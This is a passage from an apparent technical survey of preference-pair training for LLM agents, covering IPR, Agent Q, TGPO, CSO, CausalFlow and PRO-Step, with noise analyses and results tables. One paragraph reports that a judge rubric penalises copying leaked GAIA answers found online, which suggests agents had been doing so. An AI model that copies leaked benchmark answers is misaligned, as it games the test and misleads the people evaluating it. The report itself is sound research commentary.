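On WebShop, the step scores can be checked against a hand-written rule that grades each page by the best purchase still available from it. The order of the two actions in IPR's pairs agreed with this rule up to 82 per cent of the time. Agreement improved with more rollouts and with a scorer that was better at the task. However, Xiong and colleagues measured agreement with a margin of 0.35, much stricter than the 0.01 they used to build the WebShop training pairs, so the pairs the agent learned from were probably less accurate.

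Scores based on five rollouts per action can be too noisy to identify the better action. Suppose a task can only succeed or fail, and the scorer succeeds 60 per cent of the time after one action and 40 per cent after another. With five rollouts from each, the better action scores higher 63 per cent of the time, the two tie 20 per cent of the time, and the worse action scores higher 17 per cent of the time. To calculate this, add the better action's successes to the other action's failures. The total follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and a probability of 0.6, and the better action scores higher when the total exceeds five.

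With 20 rollouts each, the order is right 87 per cent of the time, tied 6 per cent and wrong 7 per cent, at four times the cost. A margin is a cheaper way to remove errors:

| Lead required, in successes out of five | Kept in the right order | Kept in the wrong order | Dropped | Share of kept pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 17% | 20% | 79% |
| At least 2 | 38% | 5% | 56% | 87% |
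| At least 3 (τ = 0.5) | 17% | 1% | 82% | 93% |

Requiring a margin leaves fewer pairs to train on, and the losses are uneven. IPR's margin on ALFWorld discards more than four-fifths of the comparisons between these two actions, but it would keep 93 per cent if their success rates were 0.9 and 0.1. A strict margin therefore keeps mostly obvious mistakes and removes most of the close decisions. Early steps are particularly affected, because an agent with many steps left can often recover from a poor choice, which keeps the true difference small. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), which trains a dialogue agent on simulated continuations of a conversation, uses a milder margin of 0.1.

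Noise in IPR also favours the expert's action. If the agent's action is just as good as the expert's and both lead to success half the time, five rollouts from each will put the expert's action ahead in 38 per cent of cases, and ahead by more than 0.5 in 5.5 per cent. IPR also requires the agent's own run to fail, which removes about half of these false alarms. In the rest, training teaches the agent to avoid an equally good action. No error in the other direction offsets this, because IPR never prefers the agent's action.

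A score of 0.6 doesn't show whether it came from 3 successes in 5 rollouts or 60 in 100. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues that a reward model should learn from the count instead of treating the ratio as the true success rate, since repeating the rollouts could produce a different ratio. Likewise, a gap of 0.2 between the scores of two actions is good evidence that one is better if each had 100 rollouts, but very weak evidence if each had five.

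Running more rollouts soon takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used roughly 23,040 hours on A100 processors to generate eight completions for each of about a million steps of mathematics. With agents, each rollout must also start from an environment restored to the exact state described in the history. If N is 5, scoring both actions at the nine non-final steps of a ten-step trajectory takes 90 rollouts and therefore 90 restorations.

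### The score depends on who continues

More rollouts reduce the noise in a score, but the score still measures what the scorer can achieve after an action. Suppose an advanced search form would lead straight to the right lamp, but the scorer rarely fills it in correctly. Opening the form might then lead to success 20 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for picking a plausible lamp from the first page. The form will score lower than the guess, and adding rollouts won't change that.

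In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) documented this effect in mathematics. They ran eight rollouts from each step of solutions that people had checked, using four models, and compared where each model's rollouts placed the first error with where people had placed it. When the rollouts placed the error too early, the model had been given correct steps but could not finish from them, usually on a question it rarely solved. When they placed it too late, the model had repaired a faulty step and reached the right answer. For the stronger of the two models examined most closely, these late placements were concentrated on questions it usually solved. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes rollout labels as highly sensitive to the model that does the sampling.

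Ding and colleagues correct for this by dividing a step's score by the model's success rate on the whole question and capping the result at 1. This helps when a reward model learns from several scorers of different ability. It does little for preference pairs, because dividing two scores by the same number cannot reverse their order. It does widen the gap between scores on hard tasks, so more pairs exceed a fixed margin.

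If the label is meant for an agent that continues as the scorer does, guessing is the better choice. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that always choosing the action with the highest exact score gives a policy at least as good as the scorer's. But the agent may learn to avoid the form and never practise using it. IPR has this risk because its scorer remains the original imitation-trained agent while the agent being trained improves. Updating the scorer each round would keep the scores current but would require repeating the rollouts.

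### Searching a tree of web pages

IPR considers one alternative at each step of an expert's path. A tree search, which needs no expert path, tries several actions from a page, continues from the results, and returns to the pages that look most promising. Every page where it has tried more than one action can supply preference pairs.

Researchers first built preference pairs from search trees for mathematical reasoning, where going back to an earlier step only means deleting text. MCTS-DPO, for example, pairs actions that have high values in the tree with actions that have low values. Liu and colleagues note that it bases those values on the model's evaluation of its own steps. Step-level value preference optimisation (SVPO) also turns the branches of a search into step-level pairs. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to agents that use websites.

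Agent Q uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the agent's actions so far. The search repeats four operations:

1. Selection. Starting from the first page, it follows the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))) until it reaches the edge of the tree. Q is the action's average reward so far, N counts visits, and c sets the appetite for exploration.
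2. Expansion. At a new page, the model proposes K actions, and the search executes one of them.
3. Rollout. The current policy continues to the end of the task, which earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Backup. The result updates the running average Q and the visit count of every action on the path.

Suppose the search has visited the first page of lamps ten times. It has applied the filter seven times with four successes, turned to the next page twice with one success, and bought the $55 lamp once without success. With c = 1, the selection scores are 0.57 + 0.54 = 1.11 for the filter, 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38 for the next page and 0 + 1.07 = 1.07 for the purchase. The search therefore turns to the next page, although the filter has a higher success rate. If that rollout succeeds, the average for the next page rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

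This concentrates effort on good actions, which works well for finding a solution but less well for producing comparisons, because the losing action is often one the search abandoned early. Here the value of the purchase is based on a single rollout.

Agent Q supplements these thin averages with the model's own opinion. A frozen copy of the base model picks the most useful of the K proposed actions, then the most useful of the remainder, and so on until it has ranked them all. The value used for training is a weighted average,

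Q = α Q_search + (1 − α) Q_critique

where Q_critique comes from the ranking. Two explored actions at the same page form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Unlike IPR, Agent Q puts only these two actions into the DPO loss. Each includes the model's reasoning and its explanation as well as the command.

To justify this, Putta and colleagues prove that DPO on the pairs yields the optimal policy for the whole multi-step task under a KL penalty, if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the optimal action values as rewards. The actual procedure meets these conditions only loosely. It estimates values from the current policy's rollouts and a model's ratings, and its threshold turns each difference in value into a definite preference, which discards the size of the difference that the theorem relies on.

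### What search adds before and after training

On WebShop, Putta and colleagues started from a model that bought exactly the right product in 28.6 per cent of 1,087 test tasks. DPO on whole trajectories raised this to 40.6 per cent according to their text, or 37.5 per cent according to a chart caption. Training on pairs from the search tree added 0.9 points to the DPO result. They attributed the small gain to short trajectories, averaging 6.8 steps, in which the model could work out which steps deserved credit without step-level feedback.

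Letting the agent search while carrying out a task made a larger difference. With tree search, the original model reached 48.4 per cent and the trained model 50.5 per cent, close to the human average of 50.0. The agent trained on whole trajectories almost never looked past the first page of results. Tree search overcomes this by forcing the agent to try other actions.

They also tested the method on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site, where tasks took 13.9 steps on average. GPT-4V decided whether each booking had succeeded, from the action history and the final screen. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded 18.6 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on 600 of its successful trajectories raised that to 67.2. Further training from there gave these results:

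| Training after fine-tuning on successes | Success without search, % | Success with search, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8 | not reported |
| DPO on tree pairs, values from rollouts only | 75.2 | not reported |
| Agent Q, with the model's critique | 81.7 | 95.4 |

The third row isolates the effect of comparing branches, which added 3.4 points over DPO on whole trajectories with the same kind of outcome feedback. The critique added another 6.5 points, so most of Agent Q's advantage over whole-trajectory DPO came from a model's judgement of the actions rather than from the rollouts. On this longer task, training also added 11.1 points to an agent that could already search, compared with 2.1 on WebShop.

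To try a second action, an agent that searches while carrying out a task must return to the page where it took the first, and a live website may not let it undo a booking or a payment. Putta and colleagues note that a search can make many mistakes that are difficult to reverse. Training on the search results avoids this problem once the agent is in use, but the agent still experiments on a real site while collecting the data.

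### Later search methods for agents

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MCTS-EP*, alternated tree search with training by imitation on the successful trajectories it found and by DPO on the pairs it produced. They tested an 8-billion-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter vision model. A critic model decided which nodes to expand, and any difference in value was enough to make a pair. A search with up to three branches per node and three simulations took four minutes per ALFWorld task on two A100 GPUs. With so few simulations and no minimum margin, many of the labels must be noisy.

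Their agent reached 92 per cent success on the text version of ALFWorld and an average reward of 0.81 on WebShop. They list 75 per cent and 0.72 for IPR, but copied those figures from Xiong and colleagues, who used older base models.

In ablations on the visual version of ALFWorld, removing DPO left success unchanged at 87 per cent and only lengthened the average trajectory from 9.9 to 11.8 steps. Removing the imitation of successful searches cut success to 53 per cent. On WebShop, removing DPO cut the reward from 0.81 to 0.68. The benchmarks may differ because ALFWorld trajectories either succeed or fail, so filtering for success already selects good behaviour, while many WebShop purchases are partly right, so the difference between good and mediocre actions matters more.

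A tree can also be built from ordinary trajectories. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran each web task several times and merged pages whose addresses matched, along with either their screenshots or the actions that followed. The merged pages showed that outcome labels fit individual steps poorly. When every action took the label of its whole trajectory, 38.7 per cent of the labels on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, conflicted with another label for the same action on the same page. On a smaller set of Chinese shopping tasks, the figure was 27.0 per cent.

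Merging removes the conflicts, and each page with several outgoing actions supplies pairs. TGPO ranks the actions by how directly they lead to the goal, with a penalty for going in circles and points for valid formatting and for having the intended effect. It weights each pair's DPO loss by

|r⁺ − r⁻| / (standard deviation of the rewards at that page)

The weight is meant to emphasise important decisions. But when a page has only two actions, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between them, so the weight is the same whether the gap is large or tiny. The weight can distinguish pairs only at pages with three or more actions.

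A 14-billion-parameter agent trained with TGPO completed 38.4 per cent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.0 for DPO and 31.8 for imitation. The 4.4-point lead over DPO, about 13 tasks, does not measure the benefit of merging, because DPO also used step labels from the tree. KTO, which learns from examples individually marked good or bad, provides a better test. Its success rate rose from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent when it used labels from the merged tree instead of whole trajectories.

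Merging has a theoretical drawback, because two runs may reach the same page after different actions, and an agent that remembers those actions then has two different histories. The DPO loss remains valid only if the training data shows both actions in a preference pair after the same history.

Desktop software has no undo function that restores an earlier state, so *TreeCUA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) resets the computer, replays the recorded actions and checks that the screen matches the earlier one. Its exploring agent branches from shared states towards different goals, which gives preference pairs without comparing values. If opening the chart menu led to one finished task and opening the print menu led to another, each action is preferred under the instruction for its own task and dispreferred under the instruction for the other.

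Both actions in each pair work, so these pairs teach an agent to follow the instruction. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 of them raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, from 34.6 to 36.6 per cent. On 120 tasks in unfamiliar applications, success rose from 26.7 to 30.8 per cent, a gain of about five tasks. Branching can also happen within a single action. *MobileIPL* (2025) builds a tree of a phone agent's reasoning steps, scores each finished action against the correct one, and forms pairs of reasoning steps.

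### Branches as a source of credit in reinforcement learning

By 2026, researchers were also using branches for reinforcement learning. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether branching is a good use of rollouts by comparing eight independent attempts per question with four attempts plus two continuations of each, started from random points. Both use the same expected compute, because a continuation starts partway through an attempt and needs about half as much compute as a full one.

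With a 4-billion-parameter model, branching raised average accuracy on four deep research benchmarks, which require long searches for information, from 11.28 per cent with independent attempts to 15.45 per cent. On shorter question-answering tasks, accuracy rose only from 43.66 to 44.13 per cent. Putting most of the budget into branches, with two attempts and six continuations from each, gave 14.97 per cent on deep research. These agents learned from credits passed back through the tree instead of preference pairs, but the finding is also relevant to pairs. Several attempts that share a history provide more information about a decision than the same number of separate ones, and the benefit grows with the length of the task.

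The two uses of a tree are closely related. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, when outcomes are either good or bad, its reinforcement learning update has the same gradient structure as step-level DPO. Scores have risen a good deal since IPR. *PTGPO* (2026), which assigns credit by comparing what followed from shared states, reached 92.6 on ALFWorld with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Without the tree-based credit, it scored 19.8 points lower.

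## Pairs from judges, checked against outcomes

In Agent Q's restaurant-booking experiment, a model's ranking of the proposed actions added more to the success rate than comparing rollouts did. Developers can take this further by having a model, called a judge, score every step based on the task, the history and the proposed action. To compare two actions at each of nine steps, IPR needs 90 rollouts, while a judge needs 18 model calls and no environment. A judge can also score a payment before the agent makes it. However, its score is only a prediction, not an observed outcome, so some recent methods use a judge to pick promising comparisons and then check them against outcomes.

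### Scoring a step from a rubric

In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a method called critical step optimisation (CSO) around a judge of this kind. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, a written rubric and asked for a score between 0 and 1. Correct code carries 35 per cent of the weight because their agent writes its actions as code. The rest is split into 25 per cent for relevance to the task, 20 per cent for building on earlier steps, 15 per cent for use of the available information and 5 per cent for the quality of the written reasoning.

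These weights affect which mistakes the judge can find. Suppose the shopping agent buys the $55 lamp with a line of code that runs perfectly. A judge might award 1.0 for the code, 0.25 for relevance, 0.25 for building on earlier steps, 0 for use of information (the agent ignored the price limit) and 0.5 for reasoning (which was vague). The weighted score is 0.49. That is poor on the rubric's scale, but CSO treats an action as a possible mistake only if it scores below 0.45, so it would not flag this purchase.

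### How a judge's errors enter the pairs

The most direct evidence on judges comes from steps that people have labelled. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful. The agents used search engines, command lines and other tools, and a quarter of the trajectories were attempts at GAIA questions. The experts gave the same label 89.1 per cent of the time before settling their differences. Three leading models matched the final labels only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of the time, even though the experts had those models' labels for reference, which should have raised agreement. The judge models were biased towards positive labels and often confused harmless exploration with mistakes.

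The human labels also show that a run's outcome is a poor guide to the quality of its individual steps. In failed GAIA runs, 27.1 per cent of the steps were helpful, and in successful runs, 12.4 per cent were harmful.

Some of a judge's errors cancel in a preference pair. If the judge scores every action 0.2 too high, the order of two actions after the same history doesn't change. Errors that depend on the action, such as overrating confident reasoning, do not cancel. More rollouts average out luck, but asking the same judge again mostly repeats its bias. Choosing the highest-scored of several candidates increases the effect of this bias. If a judge overrates one useless alternative in ten, it will overrate at least one in a set of five 41 per cent of the time.

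Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of such errors on training. They treated each function in a program as a step, because unit tests can check a function by running it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the test results solved 12.8 per cent of BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 difficult programming problems. When GPT-5.4 mini supplied the function labels instead, the model solved 9.5 per cent, or five fewer problems. This was worse than training on whole-program results alone (11.5 per cent) and worse than the model before training (10.1 per cent). The judge agreed with the tests on 94.1 per cent of failing functions but on only 52.2 per cent of passing ones, so it marked down much of the correct code. The loss in this experiment scores each function separately, so the judge's severity could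 not cancel out as it might in a pair.

### Testing the alternatives that a judge likes

Outcomes are easier to judge than steps. For computer-use agents, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agreement with human labels was lower for process than for outcome in all three settings tested. CSO accordingly uses the judge to propose pairs and the outcome to accept or reject them.

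It begins with the agent's own failures. The agent attempts the training tasks, and CSO keeps only the failed trajectories. At every step of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives to what the agent did, and the judge, which is the same model, scores all six actions. A step becomes a candidate if

score(agent's action) < 0.45 and score(best alternative) > 0.65

CSO then executes each alternative that scored above 0.65 and lets the agent finish the task from there. If the agent succeeds, CSO pairs the alternative with the original action as a preference pair; otherwise it discards the alternative. Training applies the standard DPO loss to each pair, with β at 0.5. A second round uses new failures from the improved agent, with the first-round model as the reference policy.

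Because the histories come from the agent, the pairs cover situations that its own mistakes lead to, which IPR's expert histories leave out. Having the agent finish the task also filters out actions that only a stronger model could build on. But DPO also needs the action to be at least somewhat likely under the reference policy, and this check doesn't test for that.

A switch from failure to success is also weaker evidence that the original action was a mistake than it looks, because it can happen by luck. Suppose that from some history the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time whichever sensible action it takes. After a failed run, a single new branch would then succeed 40 per cent of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 92 per cent of the time. CSO does not repeat the original action to see whether it would fail again, so the only other evidence that it was a mistake is the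 judge's low score.

### What CSO gained

Li and colleagues trained CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They tested it on the 103 text-only GAIA questions and on 100 XBench-DeepSearch tasks, which require long web searches.

| Training | GAIA, % correct | XBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9 | 23 |
| Further imitation of the agent's own successes | 34.9 | 20 |
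| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
| DPO on judge scores at every step | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR, their version | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

The CSO paper describes its version of IPR as pairing steps from successful trajectories with the corresponding steps from failed ones. The original IPR scores both actions by rollouts, so this table does not show how CSO compares with the original.

CSO leads this version of IPR by five questions on GAIA, two from the easiest level and three from the middle one. It leads step-level DPO by four tasks on XBench. If two equally good agents each answered a separate set of 103 questions, their scores would differ by five or more questions about half the time. Using the same questions for both agents and running the tests three times, as Li and colleagues did, makes the comparison somewhat more precise. By the same calculation, a gap as large as CSO's 14-question gain over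 SFT would arise about one time in twenty, so that gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

GAIA is also an awkward test for an agent with web access, because datasets containing answers to it are online. The judge's rubric includes a warning that these answers are often wrong and a penalty for actions that copy them, which suggests that agents had been finding these answers.

Removing one filter at a time shows what each contributes:

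| Filters on the pairs | Pairs | GAIA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and outcome | 671 | 49.5 |
| Outcome only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Checking outcomes removed 84 per cent of the pairs the judge alone would have supplied, and the agent trained on the rest answered six more questions than one trained on all of them. Some of the discarded pairs may still have been right, because the agent can make a good replacement and then fail for another reason. Without the judge, CSO found almost three times as many successful alternatives, many of them presumably at steps where the judge had flagged no clear mistake. Some of these alternatives will correct real errors that the judge missed, and others will have succeeded by luck. Training on all of them lowered the score by only one question, so the judge's main contribution in CSO is to reduce the number of rollouts needed.

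The best pairs combined a successful expert action with a failed action by the agent. The GAIA score was 46.6 when both actions came from the expert and 42.7 when both came from the agent. This fits the idea that the dispreferred action should be a mistake the agent makes itself, although the three-point gap between the best pairs and the expert-only pairs is only three questions. Using three alternatives per step gave 46.6, and increasing the number from five to seven did not raise the score.

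The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of method. On the 39 easiest GAIA questions, CSO scored 61.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and 53.3 with GPT-4.1. With an open model, Qwen3-235B, as the teacher, it scored 56.4, well above the SFT agent's 46.2. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, CSO answered one fewer question correctly on the full set of 103. Li and colleagues call these thresholds tighter and report slightly fewer candidate steps, but the rule as written would admit every step that the original thresholds admit.

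They also counted the tokens needed to build the training data, excluding those used to run the agent on the training tasks, which all the methods share. DPO on judge scores needed 141 million, CSO 168 million and ETO, which samples whole expert trajectories, 212 million. Verification therefore took 19 per cent more tokens than judging alone. The comparison does not separately list the tokens used to generate the five expert alternatives at each step, and it counts a token from the 8-billion-parameter agent the same as one from a much more expensive commercial model. It also omits IPR, the method whose computational demands CSO was meant to avoid.

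On the easiest questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the SFT agent by the third round of training. IPR reached 56.4% in the second round and stayed there, while CSO reached 61.5% and stayed there. IPR and CSO differ by only two questions out of 39, but ETO's decline matches what Song and colleagues saw when they ran too many rounds.

### Finding the faulty step by changing it

CSO relies on a judge to identify where a trajectory went wrong, but reading a log is a poor way to find the error. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, cite a test in which leading models identified the faulty step only 14.2 per cent of the time. CausalFlow instead tries changing each step in turn. A model writes up to three corrected versions of the step, CausalFlow recomputes the rest of the trajectory for each, and the step counts as responsible if any version turns failure into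 success. CausalFlow keeps the successful version closest to the original wording.

Small edits suit DPO well. The tokens before the first change have the same probability in both actions, so they cancel in the margin, and less of the training signal goes into differences of style.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed trajectories, or 42.7 per cent, at a cost of 5 to 15 cents each. The share ranged from 21.9 per cent on hard web questions, where missing information was often the problem, to 52.4 per cent on school mathematics. Only the 201 repairs to short Python programs were checked by running the changed program. For the others, a model predicted or graded the outcome. People who checked a sample of the web-browsing repairs confirmed 45 of the 51 clear cases. The prompt for the corrections also contained the right answer. Without it, the success rate of proposed corrections on the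 hard web questions fell from 62.6 to 41.4 per cent. Bonagiri and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the resulting pairs, so the pairs' value for training is unknown.

CausalFlow has the same weakness as CSO: a step can look responsible because a retry got lucky. Nechnech and colleagues ran the kind of control that would settle this. In failing programs, they replaced the functions that had failed their unit tests with correct versions, which repaired 74.9 per cent of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9 per cent, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2 per cent. Some repairs therefore happen wherever one intervenes, but the tests clearly helped identify the right functions to replace.

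Another way to find the step is to compare a failed trajectory with a successful one. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, uses a vision-language model to find where the two diverge. It then builds two preference pairs. In the first, the corrected action is preferred to the mistake. In the second, which starts from the screen after the mistake, stopping to reflect is preferred to continuing blindly, so the pairs train the agent to recover from mistakes as well as avoid them.

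### Right answers from flawed steps

An outcome check will pass a careless but lucky action. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) addresses this by combining a judge with an outcome check. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, labelled 109,664 steps good or bad using a six-part rubric, which required that each step add something and that the retrieved documents support its claims. An 8-billion-parameter judge learned from these labels to write a reason and then a verdict.

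PRO-Step uses this judge in a tree search. Each step s receives the value

V(s) = Q(s) + 0.3 × verdict(s)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Q(s) averages results from further down the tree, which include the match between final answers and the correct answer as well as the judge's verdicts on unfinished trajectories. Two steps after the same history form a pair if their values differ. The search yielded 15,877 pairs after Kim and colleagues removed those with little difference in final result.

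When the search used final answers alone, 19.8 per cent of the preferred trajectories contained a flawed step but reached the right answer. With the judge, the share was 10.7 per cent. After training, the share of the agent's correct answers that involved at least one flawed step fell from 40.3 to 26.8 per cent. QwQ-32B applied the same rubric in this evaluation, so the agent partly improved at satisfying that rubric.

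The labels are more trustworthy for some kinds of step than for others. Human checkers agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with ones from Claude Opus 4.7. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning.

PRO-Step's trained agent exactly matched the reference answer on an average of 34.5 per cent of questions across five sets, against 32.7 per cent without the judge. The gain is uncertain, because raising the judge's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score to 31.4, while raising it to 1.0 gave 33.4. This uneven pattern suggests that scores vary by a point or two between training runs. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning on final answers, averaged 32.0 and used about 170,000 training questions,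 compared with PRO-Step's 5,000.

In PRO-Step, unlike in CSO, the final outcome filter made no difference to accuracy. Without it there were 39,578 pairs and the score was 34.7. Outcomes already contribute to the values in PRO-Step's tree, so the filter may have had little left to remove.

An outcome check also cannot detect an unsuitable style. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took questions that the agent had failed, showed the base model the judge's criticism and had it try again from the last sound step. Adding pairs from the successful retries raised DPO's accuracy on its training pairs from 81 to 91 per cent but cut the exact-match score from 34.5 to 23.8. The retries were full of comments on the criticism, which the agent never receives in use. Actions from outside the agent are not harmful in themselves, since CSO's expert actions helped. But CSO's expert saw the same history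 as the agent, while the base model also saw the judge's criticism when it wrote the retries.

### What the dispreferred action adds

*UI-TARS* (2025), an agent that operates graphical interfaces, uses DPO on pairs of bad actions and their corrections. Training the agent to imitate the corrections would be simpler, but it would make no use of the errors.

In the lamp example, the probabilities again start at 0.2 for the filter, 0.4 for the purchase and 0.4 for the next page. Suppose the policy is a simple table with one adjustable number per action, and training continues until the filter reaches 0.34. Imitation takes the extra probability equally from the other two actions, leaving each at 0.33. DPO on the filter and the purchase reduces the purchase to 0.25 and leaves the next page at 0.41. Training on the pair therefore lowers the probability of the known mistake without lowering that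 of an action nobody has criticised. The effect is less precise in a real network, because the actions share weights.

Training can also use bad actions without pairing them, as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) does. If ρ is an action's log ratio, KTO raises

σ(β(ρ − z)) for a good action and σ(β(z − ρ)) for a bad one

where z is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. DPO compares two actions after the same history, so anything peculiar to that history cancels. KTO compares each action with a general baseline, which makes it usable when a step has no alternative but gives up that cancellation.

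Kim and colleagues trained on the same steps with DPO, KTO and imitation of the preferred steps. The average exact-match scores were 34.5 for DPO, 30.2 for imitation and 28.0 for KTO. KTO came last largely because of Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but makes up a fifth of the average. Without Bamboogle, KTO and imitation both score about 30 and DPO scores 34. KTO may also have been undertrained, because it used a quarter of the others' learning rate for the same single pass through the data. The comparison between DPO and imitation is better controlled, since those two runs used the same learning rate and batch size.

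Other experiments show no general advantage for pairs. With step labels from TGPO's merged trees, KTO did as well as DPO on Online-Mind2Web. On 50 shopping tasks from the Chinese site Taobao, Chen and colleagues report 77.6 per cent for KTO and 72.1 for DPO, a difference of about three tasks. In Nechnech and colleagues' code experiments, KTO on whole programs matched or slightly beat DPO on the hardest problems for the two larger models. Good labels for single steps can evidently be as useful as comparisons. The case for pairs is clearer when the judge's severity varies from one history to another.

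### The size of the gap

Turning two scores into a preference pair keeps their order but discards the gap between them. In CSO, scores of 0.44 and 0.66 produce the same label as 0.05 and 0.95, and DPO weights both pairs equally at the start of training. A pair also doesn't show whether the preferred action was good or only less bad than the other, though CSO's upper threshold and outcome check help ensure that it was good. PRO-Step loses less information than it might, because 98 per cent of its pairs have a score gap of at least 0.2.

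TGPO tries to restore the distance between the two actions in a pair by weighting the pair's loss. It scores actions on a finer scale than good or bad. The main component of the score is the minimum number of steps needed to finish the task, divided by the length of the route through the action. If the task needs four steps, an action on a five-step route earns 0.8 and one on an eight-step route earns 0.5. A vision-language model adds a point if the action changed the page as intended, which is a much narrower judgement than whether the action was wise.

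TGPO reached 78.6 per cent on the Taobao tasks, 6.5 points above DPO, and its agent took 8.7 steps per task instead of 9.9. The comparison does not separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the scores that rank the actions. KTO, which uses no gaps, came within a point of TGPO on the same tasks.

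## How much of a trajectory to compare

The methods described so far differ widely in how much of a trajectory they put into a preference pair. CSO and Agent Q compare two single actions, other methods compare runs of a few steps, IPR compares everything from a given step to the end of the task, and ETO compares whole trajectories. A longer comparison can capture behaviour that helps only after several actions, but it also penalises more harmless actions for each mistake, and the derivation of the DPO loss then needs extra conditions.

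### Single actions as policy improvement

When two actions follow the same history, the normalising term cancels exactly, as in the single-step derivation. This holds even if the environment is unpredictable, because the comparison ends before the environment responds. What the agent learns from the pair depends on what the labels measure.

Suppose the step scores are values under the old policy: Q_old(s, a) is the average final reward if the agent takes action a after history s and then carries on as before. Suppose also that the old policy serves as the reference, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores as rewards. The policy that fits the labels is then

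π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) exp(Q_old(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

This policy maximises the average score minus β times the divergence from the old policy. The old policy's divergence from itself is zero, so the new policy's average score must be at least as high after every history. The policy improvement theorem then implies that an agent that makes all its choices this way earns at least as much reward as under the old policy. Scoring the new policy's actions and training again gives a further improvement. Repeating this cycle approximates policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

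In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for preferences between finished conversations. The difference between two policies is a sum of differences at individual histories, so improving each local choice serves the overall goal.

For repeated rounds to work, the scores have to keep up with the agent. Take again the shopping agent that can either open an advanced search form or guess a lamp from the first page. A guess succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The form always leads to the right lamp if the agent fills it in correctly, but at first it manages this only 20 per cent of the time. It starts by choosing each option equally often. With β = 0.5, and each round's policy serving as the next round's reference, training on single-action pairs from both pages gives:

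| Round | Fills in form correctly | Opens form, scores updated | Succeeds, scores updated | Opens form, original scores | Succeeds, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 52% | 68% | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 99% | 76% | 85% | 23% | 54% |

In the first round, the agent learns to open the form less often, which is right while it cannot use the form. Once it can, updated scores favour opening the form, but the original scores, like those from IPR's fixed scorer, still favour avoiding it. In CSO's second round, the improved agent completes the rollouts itself, which is closer to policy iteration.

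The table also assumes that the labels reflect the size of each gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that the better action wins 55 per cent of comparisons. IPR, Agent Q and CSO use labels that give only the order, so the ideal margin is infinite, and if the first round ran to completion the agent would always guess. That would still be an improvement, from 30 to 40 per cent, but the agent would stop opening the form and so produce no more pairs from which to learn how to use it.

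Single-action pairs also require two actions after the same history, because scores from different histories can rank a poor action above a good one. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time from a page of suitable lamps and 20 per cent of the time from a page of lampshades. A poor click on the first page might score 0.7 and a good click on the second 0.4, although the poor click's advantage is −0.2 and the good click's is +0.2. *RTPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, warns that such differences between histories can be as large as the advantages themselves, or larger.

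*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a method that compares only steps with identical contexts learns nothing from a context that appears once. Developers of preference methods therefore deliberately create a second action in the same context. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) applies DPO to single actions, each of which may be a reply to the user or a set of tool calls.

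Shani and colleagues object to collecting preferences on single turns. When a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question, asking the user for details may be better than answering, but a rater cannot know this without seeing how the conversation continues. This is a good argument against judging an action alone, but a weaker one against using rollouts, which show the continuation.

### DMPO and the normalising term

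The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps. If one applies the single-step formula to each step and subtracts the dispreferred trajectory from the preferred one, this remains:

β Σ_t log Z(s_t⁺) − β Σ_t log Z(s_t⁻)

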